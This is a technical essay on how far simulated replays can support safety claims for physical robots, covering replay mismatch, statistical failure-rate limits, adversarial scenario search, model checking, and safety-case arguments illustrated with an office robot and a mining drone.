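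A replay can match a recorded incident but have the wrong explanation. An impact at 0.27 metres per second fits both a robot that started braking after 0.3 seconds on a slippery floor and a robot with good brakes that started braking after 0.87 seconds on a good floor. The first explanation calls for a lower speed limit and the second for a software repair. Either the logged time of the brake command or the time of the impact could distinguish the two cases. The impact comes 1.85 seconds after the last scan in the first case and 1.49 seconds after it in the second.

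A replay that matches the recorded outcome is less convincing if it took repeated attempts to get the match. *R2S-Eval* (2026) replays recorded arm movements in a simulator, where a slight error in an object's position can turn a real success into a failure. If a replay fails, the program shifts objects by up to a centimetre in each direction, turns them and tries again, up to a limit of eight attempts. This is a practical way to recover a usable scene, but it would be risky in an accident investigation. If a wrong scene had a 20% chance of producing the recorded outcome, eight independent attempts would produce it at least once 83% of the time.

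*RoboSnap* (2026) avoids this problem by using the recorded gripper path only to test a rebuilt scene, not to adjust it. Investigators could do the same by setting the friction from separate braking trials and using the collision only to test the replay.

### When the robot departs from the recording

Recorded sensor data stop being correct as soon as the robot does something new. Suppose the original robot drove towards a wall at 1.2 metres per second and the repaired software drives at 0.8. After two seconds, the recorded scans show the wall 2.4 metres closer, but the repaired robot would have moved only 1.6 metres. The error in the distance is

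e(t) = | ∫ (v_recorded − v_new) dt |

which comes to 0.8 metres and keeps growing.

The error can make new software look worse or better than it is. If the new software brakes early, the test may count a collision that would not have happened. If the original robot swerved around a trolley, all later scans show a clear path, so software that drives straight into the trolley would appear safe.

Recorded people can't respond to changes in the robot's behaviour either. Someone who jumped back from a fast robot will also jump back from a slow one in the replay. A closed-loop simulation can let the person react, but its developers have to make assumptions about how people behave.

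SimuGuard's corrected replays are also open loop. After the tool keeps the can in the basket, the arm still repeats the movements the policy chose when the can was flying away. This may be one reason these replays raised the success rate on the five tasks only from 83.1% to 87.3%, while the policy reached 98% in new live runs. The comparison is rough because the live runs also used a different correction.

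For the slippery floor, the developers could first apply the recorded commands to check that the reconstruction reproduces the collision. They would then start again with the repaired software in control and let the simulator calculate new sensor data. If the repair is a speed limit of 1 metre per second, the robot rolls 0.30 metres, brakes over 0.83 metres and stops 0.37 metres short of the person. The developers should confirm this with a trial on the real floor, preferably using measurements that they did not use to adjust the simulator. *When the World Is the Test Suite* describes SimEX, a system that similarly corrects its simulator with a small number of physical trials and then uses it to diagnose failures and screen repairs.

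### Two documented reconstructions

Fremont and colleagues reconstructed four of their track runs, including the one in which the car hit the dummy. They took the timing of the dummy's movements from the recorded data and simulated each run five times, with Apollo making its decisions live.

The reconstruction was approximate. The simulated pedestrian simply walked straight ahead, paused and walked on. Apollo would not drive from the recorded starting position, so the researchers had to move the simulated car slightly. The simulated car also turned more sharply than the real one, possibly because the simulator did not model a slight uphill slope precisely.

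The researchers compared the paths with the Skorokhod distance, which measures the largest mismatch between two runs in position and time. One metre of displacement counts as 1, as does one second of delay. For the collision run, the average distance between the real car and its simulated copies was 10.88. The copies differed from each other by 3.67 on average, even though they had identical settings. The simulator was deterministic, so the researchers attribute this variation to Apollo or its connection to the simulator. They do not report whether the simulated car also hit the pedestrian.

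The researchers viewed the recorded data in a program that shows what Apollo detected, predicted and planned, and found that it had failed to detect the dummy for at least one second. They hypothesise that this caused the collision. Fault injection could test the hypothesis by hiding the simulated pedestrian from Apollo for the same period and checking whether the car hits it. The researchers checked the reconstruction themselves and published their data and analysis scripts for others to examine.

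ANYbotics' reconstruction was looser because it reproduced a type of situation rather than one recorded event. After field tests revealed the two new types of failure, the company's developers asked the study's first author to build simulated tests that targeted them. An earlier version of the tool, made for drones, can rebuild a particular flight by adjusting simulated obstacles to match the flight log, but Khatiri and colleagues left adapting this function to ANYmal for future work.

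The company's engineers rated the approach's usefulness on a scale of 1 to 5, giving it an average of 4.4 for checking a repair and 3.3 for finding the root cause of a failure. Three of the eight thought turning a real failure into a simulated test was a lot of work. The failures and test results are confidential, so outsiders cannot check how closely the simulated failures resembled those in the field.

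## What passed replays say about untested situations

The claim that a robot always stops in time covers every case in its operating domain. A single failing replay refutes it for the simulated robot, but applying that result to the physical robot requires first ruling out a simulator error such as the flying can. A passing replay supports the claim only for the scripted case. For example, a pass in the stopping test doesn't show whether the robot would stop in time if it were moving faster or the person were closer. Repeating the same replay a thousand times adds no further evidence about safety.

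A passed replay can be evidence about a situation it didn't test if there is reason to expect the same result there. A slower robot needs less distance to stop, so one that stops in time at 1.2 metres per second should also do so at 0.4, provided that the software treats both speeds alike. But if a programmer had turned off the watchdog below 0.5 metres per second to avoid nuisance stops at the charging dock, the slower robot would hit the person, and the replay at 1.2 metres per second would still pass.

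### How many different cases it takes

Suppose a tester draws cases at random from the conditions in which the robot will work, each independently of the others. If the robot fails in a share p of all such cases, it passes n cases in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which such a clean series would still happen 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

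The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for large n the limit is close to 3/n.

| Independent cases, all passed | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or one in 10,000 |

A thousand identical replays test only one case, so they support only the limit in the top row, even if the tester drew that case at random. Counting them as a thousand cases would wrongly give a limit of 0.3%.

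The 95% means that a robot with a failure rate above the limit would pass all n cases less than 5% of the time, not that the robot is 95% likely to be safe.

Whether one failure in 10,000 is acceptable depends on how often the situation arises. If each robot in a fleet of 1,000 met it once a month, the fleet would meet it 12,000 times a year and hit somebody about once a year.

If one of 300 cases fails, the limit rises from 1.0% to about 1.6%. After repairing the software, the developer needs a fresh random sample to bring the limit back to 1.0%. Rerunning the same 300 cases is not enough, because the developer has now adapted the software to them.

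The cases also have to be independent. Suppose the 300 cases come from 30 corridors, each tried at ten speeds. If failures depend mainly on the corridor, for example on how shiny its floor is, the sample provides little more evidence than 30 independent cases, and the limit is closer to 9.5%.

### Why hand-written scripts don't fit the formula

Test scripts cover the situations their writers thought of, and the programmers probably had the same situations in mind when they wrote the software. Suppose that 5% of real encounters happen at glass doors and the robot fails in all of them. If no script contains a glass door, the robot can pass all 300 scripts even though its real failure rate is 5%, five times the limit in the table. If the 300 cases were instead drawn at random from real encounters, the chance of missing every glass door would be 0.95³⁰⁰, or about one in five million.

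Authors often choose cases that are harder than average. Passing them is more impressive than passing ordinary ones, but there is no formula for calculating a failure rate from that difficulty.

Developers can get closer to a random sample by recording speeds, distances, floors and people's movements during supervised operation and drawing cases from the records. A new robot has no such records, and a few weeks of recording will miss most rare conditions.

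Even a perfect sample of replays only gives an upper limit on the simulated robot's failure rate. Suppose 2% of real encounters happen on floors as slippery as the one in the earlier collision, while the simulator gives every floor a good grip. All 30,000 replays could pass, and the real robot would still fail in about 2% of encounters. Running more replays would lower the calculated limit without making the real robot any safer.

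### Choosing cases deliberately

Most randomly drawn cases are uneventful, so developers also choose cases more likely to cause trouble. The simplest way is to script known hazards, as in the stopping test. This takes few runs and checks each safeguard directly, but it covers only the hazards somebody has listed.

Situation coverage starts from a list of the situations a robot may meet and measures how many of them the tests have included. Guidance from the University of York describes SASSI, a method of this kind for robots that work beside people. In SASSI, macro-level components, such as the layout and lighting of a work cell, define how a run starts. Micro-level situations, such as an operator approaching a welder that is switched on, arise during the run.

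The tester writes each micro-level situation as a condition that a program can check:

distance(operator, welder) < 1 m ∧ welder active

This condition flags a hazard when one occurs and shows whether the tests ever put the robot in that position. A thousand runs in which the operator never went near the welder would be poor evidence about welding accidents. The condition may also flag harmless runs, because it doesn't account for any barrier between the operator and the welder. According to the York guidance, it is better for a monitor to err in this direction.

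Covering every combination is usually impossible. Ten settings with five values each give almost 10 million starting configurations. The guidance suggests selecting a smaller set systematically, then varying the settings that affect safety most. A tester might, for instance, require every pair of values from different settings to occur together in at least one run, which takes only a few dozen runs. Such a set can miss a failure that requires three particular values at once.

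Higher coverage also doesn't guarantee finding more failures. In the EAST experiments, random selection covered fewer combinations than EAST but found more failure patterns. The York guidance states that observing no hazards in testing is not enough to demonstrate safety.

Tests can cover every value on a finite grid, as with the 1,600 combinations in PIER or the 216 storeroom cases. For names, rooms and approval states, the grid can contain everything that the gate distinguishes. Time and distance are continuous, so there are always gaps between the tested values. If a tester shifts the time of a fault in steps of 50 milliseconds, and the software mishandles faults only within a 10-millisecond window, the tests will miss that window four times out of five.

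### Searching for the worst human behaviour

Human behaviour can vary in far more ways than any grid of tests can cover. A program can instead search for the behaviour that causes an accident. Huck, Ledermann and Kröger (2020) tried this in a simulated factory cell in *Simulation-based Testing for Early Safety-Validation of Robot Systems*. Fences, a laser scanner and a light curtain, which detects anyone passing through its beams, were supposed to keep a worker from touching the robot while it moved. They planted three flaws to see whether the search would find them.

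The simulated worker had 30 possible actions, each combining a step or turn with a posture such as leaning forward. An attempt consisted of eight actions and lasted 1.6 seconds, which allows about 656 billion sequences. The program used Monte Carlo tree search, a method that tries out sequences and returns more often to the beginnings that have scored well. After each action it received a reward:

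reward = e^v / (d² + 1)

Here v is the speed of the robot's fastest joint in metres per second, and d is the distance between worker and robot in metres. When the robot moves at 1 metre per second, the reward is 0.27 at 3 metres and 2.72 when the robot is within reach. The search therefore steers the worker towards the moving robot.

Each test allowed up to 200 attempts. The table shows how many of ten tests found the hazard.

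| Planted flaw | Random actions | Tree search, version 1 | Tree search, version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner zone too narrow | 3 | 10 | 10 |
| Robot's elbow reaches into a maintenance bay | 3 | 8 | 9 |
| Part of the fence missing | 8 | 10 | 10 |

Huck and colleagues assume that the robot behaves deterministically for a given human behaviour. An engineer can therefore replay a dangerous sequence, repair the cell and search again.

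In the table, Version 1 missed the elbow hazard in two of ten tests. At that rate, an engineer who thought there was a 50% chance of such a flaw could lower the estimate to roughly 17% after a search that found nothing. This holds only for flaws about as easy to find as this one. The researchers also used one starting point for the first flaw and another for the other two, and starting points are harder to choose when nobody knows where the flaws are. Huck and colleagues accept that their method can find counterexamples but cannot guarantee safety.

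*Testing Robot System Safety by creating Hazardous Human Worker Behavior in Simulation* (Huck, Ledermann and Kröger, 2021) examines mistakes in a work routine. A worker fetches parts for a robot arm, and a driverless vehicle takes the finished parts away. The worker can walk to the other station, pick up a part, put it down or wait. There are 4,096 possible sequences of six such actions. The researchers used a simple model of the workflow to remove the impossible ones, such as putting down a part before picking one up, which left 266.

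The search first simulated sequences at normal walking speed, starting with those that had the fewest basic errors, such as leaving out an action or swapping two. For the riskiest sequences, it then varied the walking speed and the place where the worker puts the part, to find a collision above 70% of the permitted force. The researchers had again planted flaws that made such collisions possible.

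With 500 simulation runs, the search found an average of 34 hazardous sequences, compared with 26.7 for random selection. With 300 runs, it did no better than random selection, finding 16.9 compared with 17.2. This is probably because 500 runs let it try all 266 sequences once and left 234 runs for varying the details, while 300 runs let it try only 180 sequences and left 120. The hazards it found with 300 runs were closer to the normal routine, averaging 2.6 errors instead of 3.0, which makes them more plausible as human mistakes.

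A search can find only behaviour that its simulated person can show. The simulated worker in the 2021 study always took the intended path, so the simulation could not produce an accident caused by a shortcut across the vehicle's lane. Huck and colleagues describe hazards that do not appear in simulation as more concerning than false alarms.

### Scenarios written by language models

Newer generators use language models to propose difficult cases. Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026), in *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios for Safety Assurance*, tested a simulated robot that must visit numbered tiles around a circular room without hitting obstacles. One language model writes a layout, a second criticises it, and the first revises it. The simulator runs each revised layout 50 times. If the robot succeeds in 45 runs or fewer, collides more than 24 times in total or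 misses more than a quarter of the tiles on average, the generator writes similar layouts. Otherwise, it writes a different kind of layout.

Hodge and colleagues compared 512 generated layouts with two sets of 512 random ones. The robot succeeded in about 80% of runs in the random sets. In the generated set, it succeeded less often and collided more often. One of the worst layouts had a dense cluster of obstacles near the start and caused 89 collisions in 50 runs.

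It is hard to tell how much of this came from clever layouts, because the generator usually used the maximum of ten obstacles and 20 tiles, while the random sets varied both numbers. A fairer comparison would use random layouts that also have ten obstacles and 20 tiles. Some generated layouts exceeded the limit of ten obstacles, so a failure in one of them is not evidence of how the robot behaves within its stated operating domain.

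The generated layouts covered less of the room than the random ones, and Hodge and colleagues recommend using the two approaches together. They have no absolute measure of coverage. Each layout needed 50 runs because the robot's policy makes random choices. The researchers did not keep the simulator's detailed logs because of their size, so an engineer could rerun a bad layout but not necessarily reproduce a particular collision.

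### Why a failure rate from a search is not a rate in use

The 2021 search found 34 hazardous sequences in 500 runs, or about one for every 15 runs. The search deliberately looked for dangerous mistakes and ignored how rarely people make them, so this rate does not show how often a worker would be in danger during work cycles. The 2020 study adapted a method called adaptive stress testing, which also rewards a search for finding likely events. The researchers removed that reward because they wanted to find hazards regardless of their probability.

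To estimate a rate in use, a tester needs to know how common each kind of case is. For example, suppose a tester runs 100 cases on wet floors and 100 on dry ones, and the robot fails ten times, always on a wet floor. The failure rate in the test is 5%. If only 1% of real encounters happen on wet floors, the estimated rate in use is

0.01 × 10% + 0.99 × 0% = 0.1%

This works if the cases within each group are a random sample. Cases chosen by a search are not a random sample, because each new case depends on the results of earlier ones, so a search that finds no failure in 300 runs does not justify the 1% limit from the table.

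### Checking every path through a model

Model checking, the method behind the verified stop function in *Safe-ROS*, covers every state of a model instead of sampling. *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases of Control Software for Robots* (Yan, Foster and colleagues, 2026) uses it for a robot that delivers mail between eight offices and recharges at a ninth location. The battery holds 20 units, each move uses one, and charging adds four at a time. At every step, the robot stays where it is or moves to a neighbouring office, with each option equally likely. From Office 3, it stays, goes to Office 2 or goes to Office 5, each with probability one third.

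One requirement was that the robot's probability of running out of power in any given office must be less than 0.5. The model checker PRISM confirmed this for all eight offices. Each check covered 643,972 states and took about 40 seconds. Replays with different seeds could only have estimated these probabilities from a sample of the robot's possible routes.

The result is exact, but the requirement is weak. A robot that has run out of power at one office can't run out at another, so the eight probabilities add up to the chance of getting stranded anywhere. If each were 12%, every check would pass even though the robot would be stranded 96% of the time. Another requirement is only that the robot doesn't get stuck on at least one path, so a robot that nearly always gets stuck could satisfy it.

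The proof also applies only to the model. A real battery ages, a heavy parcel uses more power, and a closed door may force a detour. Changing the battery capacity or the charging step would require a new check. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that their requirements and models may not be valid, though they mostly used models that earlier work had validated.

Continuous quantities are also an obstacle. In another of their examples, a safety program for an underwater vehicle, the model contained real numbers that the model checker FDR could not handle. The researchers used a theorem prover instead, and proved only that the program never reaches a state in which it cannot continue.

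Model checking and replay can support each other. When a check fails, the tool may produce a counterexample, a sequence of events that breaks the requirement. A tester can turn this sequence into a replay script to test whether the actual software, with its real timing and in simulated physics, fails in the same way. If it doesn't, the model or the simulation is wrong in a way that matters.

### Combining many simulated runs with a few physical ones

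Sinha and colleagues see a statistically rigorous way to combine many imperfect simulated tests with a few real ones as part of the central challenge in evaluating general-purpose robots. A simple approach is to run some randomly drawn cases both in simulation and on hardware, and use the differences to correct the simulated failure rate:

estimated real rate = simulated rate + (missed failures − false alarms) / matched cases

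Suppose a robot arm fails in 30% of 10,000 simulated cases. In 100 matched cases, eight failures occur only on hardware and three only in simulation. The failure rate in the matched cases is 5 percentage points higher on hardware, and adding this difference to the simulated rate gives an estimated real failure rate of 35%.

The standard error, a measure of the estimate's uncertainty, is about 3.3 percentage points. With the 100 physical trials alone, it would be about 4.8 points, and reducing it to 3.3 without simulation would take roughly 200 physical trials. In this example, simulation therefore cuts the number of physical trials needed by about half, more than the 20 to 25% cited earlier from *Physical AI*.

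The number of real tests that simulation can save depends on how often simulated and real results agree case by case. In the tests with the model car, they disagreed in 12 of 29 runs, while the real car failed in only seven. Correcting the simulated failure rate with those data would have given a less certain estimate than counting the real failures alone.

The method also helps less when failures are rare, as they should be in a safety test. A real failure either also occurs in simulation or is one that the simulation misses, so

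real failure rate ≤ simulated failure rate + rate of missed failures

After 30,000 independent simulated passes, the first term on the right is at most about 0.01%. If 60 matched physical trials also produce no failures, the second term is at most 4.9%. The limit on the total is still about 4.9%, which the 60 physical trials would have established without any simulation.

Physical trials can provide more information if the tester measures braking distances instead of counting passes. The robot in the stopping test has 1.14 metres left for braking. If it brakes within 0.44 to 0.52 metres in all 60 trials, it has at least 0.62 metres to spare each time, which a count of passes would not show. Replays can then cover the timing of the brake command, as in the earlier miniature safety case.

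## How replays support a safety case

A replay shows what a program did in a simulator, whereas a safety case is about a real machine and the people near it. Developers have to connect the two with a chain of claims, any of which a reviewer can challenge. The stopping test is simple enough to show the whole chain.

### From the hazard to the replay result

The hazard is that the robot keeps moving after its scanner has failed and someone steps into its path. In this constructed example, the developers want to use the robot in one office building, and they claim:

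*On the building's dry, level floors, carrying up to 40 kilograms at up to 1.2 metres per second, the robot comes to rest within 1.3 metres of the place where it received its last scan, whenever the scanner stops sending data.*

If the robot stops within 1.3 metres, as the safety case claims, a person 1.5 metres ahead would have at least 20 centimetres to spare. The claim does not cover someone who steps out 1 metre ahead, so the safety case needs a separate argument, such as one based on a lower speed limit near doorways.

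The evidence is 240 replays that combine six speeds, four loads and ten moments of failure within the software's 0.05-second cycle. The robot stops in time in all of them. In the worst case, the robot is moving at 1.2 metres per second, the watchdog reacts 0.35 seconds after the last scan, and the simulated brakes need 0.48 metres, so the robot stops after 1.2 × 0.35 + 0.48 = 0.90 metres.

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), at the consultancy Adelard, wrote a set of templates that build safety arguments from a few standard steps, three of which appear here. "Concretion" replaces the vague claim that the robot stops in time with a precise one that specifies 1.3 metres. "Substitution" replaces a claim about the physical robot with one about the simulated robot. "Evidence incorporation" then attaches the 240 results.

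Each step needs a side claim that explains why the step is legitimate. For the substitution, the side claim is that the two robots are equivalent with respect to stopping. Bloomfield and colleagues often leave side claims out of their diagrams to save space, but a real safety case has to state and justify them.

### Five claims behind the result

The 240 passes count as evidence only if five other claims are true. The table lists one defeater for each claim, with the evidence that would rebut it.

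| Supporting claim | Possible defeater | Evidence that would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| The fault happened as scripted | The script cut off a data channel that the software doesn't use, and the robot stopped because it had reached its goal | Traces that show the last scan to reach the software and the robot's speed at that moment, plus a run with the watchdog switched off |
| The oracle is right | It measures from the moment the watchdog reacts, which leaves out up to 0.42 m | Hand-made traces with stops just inside and just outside the limit |
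| The simulator is adequate for braking | The real brakes are weaker or respond later | Braking trials with a full load on the most slippery dry floor in the building |
| The cases cover the stated domain | The watchdog works differently in reverse, and the robot never reverses in any of the cases | A list of the software's driving modes with cases for each, or a narrower claim |
| The tested software is the deployed software | The robot in the building loads a settings file with a 2.0-second watchdog | Hashes of the program and settings, read from the robot and compared with the replay records |

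The run with the watchdog switched off should fail, as the earlier storeroom run without the watcher did. If it does, that failure supports both of the first two claims. Under University of York guidance for robots that work beside people, an oracle's formula is part of the safety case, which must include an argument that the formula captures the hazard.

Suppose the developers carry out 20 braking trials. The real robot travels between 0.52 and 0.66 metres from the brake command to standstill, while the simulator always gives 0.48. The simulator therefore underestimates this distance in every trial, by up to 0.18 metres. Adding 0.18 metres to the longest simulated stop gives 1.08 metres, which is still within the claimed 1.3, so the simulator is adequate for this claim despite its error.

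The oracle has to allow for the error too, so it should fail any replay in which the robot needs more than 1.3 − 0.18 = 1.12 metres. With a 0.6-second watchdog, for example, the simulated robot would need up to 1.26 metres. The replay would pass with a limit of 1.3 metres, although the real robot might need 1.44.

Matching hashes show that the robot runs the same files, but not that it runs them equally fast, so the developers also have to measure the reaction time on the robot's own computer while it is busy. A delay of 0.1 seconds would add 12 centimetres and bring the total to 1.20 metres.

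The claim about coverage rests on a reason to expect the longest stop at full speed with a full load, and on a code inspection to confirm that no setting turns the watchdog off at lower speeds. The number of cases, 240, can't support the claim because hand-picked cases don't give a failure rate.

### What York's guidance asks for

Version 1.1 of the SACE guidance, issued in July 2026, mainly revises the verification stage. Hawkins and colleagues identify three parts to the claim that testing demonstrates a safety requirement. The system must have passed its tests, the tests must be sufficient for the requirement within the operating domain, and the developers must have carried them out in a trustworthy way. The third part includes showing that the test platform is representative enough of the real system.

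The supporting claims in the table fit this structure. Coverage concerns whether the tests are sufficient, and the other four claims determine whether the results are trustworthy.

The guidance also requires a verification plan and a log. The plan sets out each test with its required result and explains why the tests are sufficient. It has to consider coverage of the safety requirements, the features of the operating domain and their combinations, the operating scenarios, and edge cases. Edge cases are rare and hard to predict but potentially serious. For the office robot, one might be a scanner that fails just as a lift door opens.

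The log records who did what and when, which problems occurred and how the team fixed them. Suppose the person appeared too late in 12 of the 240 runs, and the developers repaired the script and ran those cases again. Without a record of this, a reviewer could not tell whether the developers had repaired the script or removed a failure.

The robot may still encounter wet floors even if the safety claim covers only dry ones. Hawkins and colleagues require a separate argument that the system remains sufficiently safe outside its defined operating context, including evidence that it detects the boundary. The developers therefore have to show how the robot or the cleaning staff will notice a wet floor, and what the robot will do then.

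York's simulation guidance adds requirements for the simulator itself. In *2.7 Using simulation*, Ryan, Fetcher and Imai ask developers to justify the role of each kind of simulation and to establish how much they need to trust it and how much they can. This assessment covers the quality of the simulation software, how realistic the sensor data is, and how far both good and bad results can be trusted.

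Developers must also justify any change they make to the system to fit the simulator. Ryan, Fetcher and Imai give an example from tests of a self-driving golf cart. The simulated laser scanner was too slow at full detail, so the team used only the data from 15 degrees either side of straight ahead. They justified this by saying it made no difference to the cases they were testing. It could make a difference in the stopping test, because the view is only 80 centimetres wide at a distance of 1.5 metres, so a person stepping in from the side would enter it late.

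### Defeaters and confidence

Bloomfield and colleagues distinguish two kinds of defeater. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe the claim is false. If the robot needed 1.4 metres to stop in a braking trial within the stated domain, that would rebut the claim about 1.3 metres. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt the claim without showing it is false. If the oracle took distances from the robot's own position estimate, the robot might still stop in time, but the 240 passes would no longer be a good reason to think so.

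Developers can answer a rebutting defeater by making a claim that denies it and looking for evidence to support that claim. If a reviewer suspects that the robot needs more than 1.3 metres on the worn floor by the loading bay, the developers can claim that it doesn't and test the robot there. To answer an undercutting defeater, they have to repair the existing evidence, in this case by giving the oracle the simulator's true positions and scoring the runs again.

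Bloomfield and colleagues suggest finding defeaters by looking for missing hazards, personal bias and insufficient test coverage, or by writing a counter-case against the claim. A colleague could write one for the office robot, arguing as persuasively as possible that it will hit someone. The counter-case should include the frozen scanner, because the claim leaves it out.

The templates by Bloomfield and colleagues also include a pattern for confidence, in which developers start with a level of confidence in a claim, assess how much doubt the defeaters add, and arrive at a revised level. A side claim has to justify the method of combining the initial confidence with the added doubt. Bloomfield and colleagues describe that method as a research topic. The assessment is often qualitative, and the developers work on each defeater until it no longer seems a significant source of doubt.

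Small doubts about individual claims can add up to a substantial doubt about the whole argument. If a reviewer is 95% confident in each of the five supporting claims and the doubts are independent, the probability that all five are true is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. However the doubts are related, the probability is at least 75%, because five doubts of 5% total no more than 25%. The reviewer may therefore still think there is almost a one in four chance that at least one claim is false. The robot might be safe even then, but the replays would not have shown it.

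### A drone that loses its radio link in a mine

*Safety assurance challenges for autonomous drones in Underground Mining Environments* (Ryan, Badyal and colleagues) describes a drone that inspects newly blasted tunnels, which people may not enter. A pilot flies it by radio, and if the link fails, the drone has to return by itself. Landing on the spot is unsafe because the battery could overheat and ignite methane or coal dust, and nobody could safely fetch the drone.

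Satellite navigation doesn't work underground, and the drone's camera faces forward, so pictures from the outward flight are of little help on the way back. The first version of the return function therefore records the pilot's commands and reverses them, which takes the drone along a route that was free of obstacles on the way out. However, like the open-loop replays of robot arms described earlier, it doesn't correct errors along the way. A drone flying down the middle of a passage 9 metres wide with its heading 5 degrees off would hit the wall after about 52 metres.

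Ryan and colleagues list four hazards for the drone: flying too close to a person or moving object, flying into a surface or stationary object while under control, losing control, and leaving the closed-off area. They concentrate on the second. Their safety case is meant to show that the risk is at least tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable. Its two main claims are that the drone's design allows safe operation and that staff operate it safely. They support the first claim with a formal model of the control software and with simulation. The second depends on procedures and training.

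They derived five requirements from the main hazard and checked whether the simulation reflected them.

| Requirement | In the simulation |
|---|---|
| Nobody adds man-made objects to the area during a flight | Met, because the simulator adds none |
| Nobody deliberately moves other objects | Possibly broken, because the physics engine may move some objects unnaturally |
| The drone uses survey markers and its surroundings to locate itself | Not observed |
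| The return function detects objects in its path and changes course | Not observed |
| If it finds no route, the drone goes to the nearest marker and hovers, then lands if the link stays down and its time runs out | Not observed |

The first two are rules for mine staff, and a simulation can't show whether staff will follow them. The other three are the drone's own safeguards against hitting a wall, so the simulation provided no evidence about the functions that matter most for the main hazard.

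The simulation still produced two useful findings during development, neither of which required an accurate copy of the mine. It revealed a logic error that kept the drone from reversing its commands, and the team corrected both the model and the code. The simulated drone also drifted off course, which strengthened the case for navigating by markers.

The simulation had several weaknesses as evidence of safety. Repeated runs gave different results, so the team could check the general behaviour of the control logic but not its coverage of all flight paths. The simulation also left out draughts, drift in the motion sensors and the time the drone takes to respond to commands.

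The tunnel walls had no collision detection, although the main hazard was flying into a surface. An oracle that relied on the simulator's collision reports would have passed a drone that flew through the rock. To detect the crash, an oracle would have had to calculate the drone's distance to the wall from the tunnel's geometry.

Ryan and colleagues conclude that such simulations help with early feedback and safety requirements but may provide only limited assurance for a mature design. Physical testing could not easily provide the missing assurance, because extensive flights in the mine would disrupt work and wear out equipment, and the team's test space did not reproduce the mine's harsh conditions.

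### How much a safety case can rely on simulation

General-purpose robots have a similar problem on a larger scale, because nobody can test them in every kitchen and workshop. Sinha and colleagues argue that a safety case for such a robot must rely on offline evaluation, because testing safety in the real world is unsafe, slow and expensive. One hazard they describe is a robot leaving a piece of plastic on a stove. Testing this thousands of times with a hot stove would be dangerous, but a simulator can check where the robot puts the plastic without modelling how it burns.

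For some machines, there is hardly any alternative to simulation. University of York guidance on spacecraft calls it vital because developers can't fully reproduce the conditions of space before launch, and updates after launch are usually expensive or impossible.

*AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) stresses how much a test environment can differ from the real setting. The paper uses "sandbox" for any controlled and monitored test environment, including a simulator. A sandbox result directly supports a claim about the runs that took place, but extending that claim to deployment requires further evidence. The paper too distinguishes repeatability from validity, calling them reproducibility and transfer.

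They grade 15 kinds of evidence as absent, weak, moderate or strong, and limit a deployment claim to its weakest necessary support:

grade of claim ≤ lowest grade among the kinds of evidence it needs

One worked example is a robot arm that does well in a large simulated test suite and is meant to work beside people. The evidence is strong in that the simulation records everything, allows controlled variation and can run at a large scale. But if nobody has validated the simulated contact forces or timing on hardware, the evidence is graded weak on those points, and the claim that the arm is safe beside people is weak too. A million more simulated runs would not change this. The office robot's safety claim would have the same weakness without its 20 braking trials.

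The rule is easy to apply but has limits. Its examples are the researchers' own judgements about hypothetical set-ups, not new experiments. The result also depends on which kinds of evidence someone considers necessary, although Singh and colleagues insist that nobody may drop one just because its grade is inconvenient. They acknowledge that strong grades for every part don't prove that the parts are sufficient together. In the earlier hardware example, a late brake command and a slippery floor were each harmless alone but together caused a collision.

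The two positions overlap. Sinha and colleagues use "offline" to cover both simulation and hardware experiments with a limited number of trials. They say the central challenge is making offline tests trustworthy enough for safety claims, which includes closing the gap between simulation and reality. Singh and colleagues also use simulation, for controlled variation and debugging, and they value paired tests in which the same robot policies do the same tasks in simulation and reality. Both papers call for deliberate attempts to make the robot fail and for evaluation that continues after deployment.

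Sinha and colleagues start from the tests that are feasible, while Singh and colleagues start from the evidence that a claim needs, though the difference is mainly one of emphasis. When the feasible tests don't provide the evidence needed, Singh and colleagues' approach is the better guide. Developers rely on simulation because physical testing is dangerous, but that danger doesn't make the simulator more accurate. If developers can't get the necessary evidence, they have to narrow the claim or change the robot.

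One such change is to add a simple, separate safeguard, such as a device that cuts motor power when the arm presses too hard. The safety case can then rely on the safeguard instead of the learned policy. Singh and colleagues warn that the safeguard needs its own evidence and must not share the policy's weaknesses. A stop command is not independent if it waits in the same blocked queue as other messages. The stop function in *Safe-ROS* was not independent either, because it used the same scanner as the navigation software.

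The disagreement hardly matters for the office robot, because its developers can test the brakes in an empty corridor in an afternoon. They have no good reason to rely on simulated braking alone.

### Changes that reopen the argument

A safety case describes a particular robot, place and set of tests. When one of them changes, the developers have to find out which claims still hold.

| Change | What it puts in doubt | What to do |
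|---|---|---|
| New software or settings | Whether the tested software is the deployed software, and whether the cases cover any new functions | Rerun all replays, add cases for new functions, and measure reaction times on the robot |
| New scanner | Whether the scripted fault resembles the way this scanner fails | Investigate its failures, script them and rerun |
| New tyres, worn brakes or heavier loads | Whether the simulator is adequate for braking | Repeat the braking trials, then update the simulator and rerun |
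| New floor or building | Whether the cases cover the domain, and whether the simulated grip is right | Test braking on the new floor and add new layouts |
| New simulator version | Whether the earlier comparison with the real brakes still applies | Rerun in both versions and compare the new one with the braking trials |
| New oracle rule | Whether earlier passes are still passes | Apply the new rule to the stored traces |

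The last change takes little work only if the traces contain all the data needed to check the new rule. If the rule limits how hard the robot brakes and nobody recorded the deceleration, the developers have to run the replays again.

Changes often happen without anyone deciding to make them. Singh and colleagues describe how evidence decays when simulator defaults, 3D models or online services change. They recommend recording exact versions and keeping the scripts needed to repeat a run. Software records will not show physical changes, such as worn brakes or polished floors.

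Hawkins and colleagues limit SACE to work before deployment, so it offers little help here. Bloomfield and colleagues have a separate template for change. Its main claims are that the agreed changes are adequate, that the team implements and deploys them correctly, and that the infrastructure for making changes is adequate. For the office robot, the third claim would cover the program that installs updates. If that program replaced the software but kept an old settings file, the robot would run a combination that nobody had tested.

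The robot could help detect gradual changes by recording its braking distance, speed and load each time it stops, which it does many times a day in normal use. A stop from 1.2 metres per second that took more than 0.66 metres would be longer than any in the original trials. The developers would then have to reopen the claim about the simulator, even though the software had not changed.

### Replays as regression tests

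A regression test is a rerun after a change to check that everything that used to work still does. Deterministic replays suit regression testing well for the same reason they suit checking a repair.

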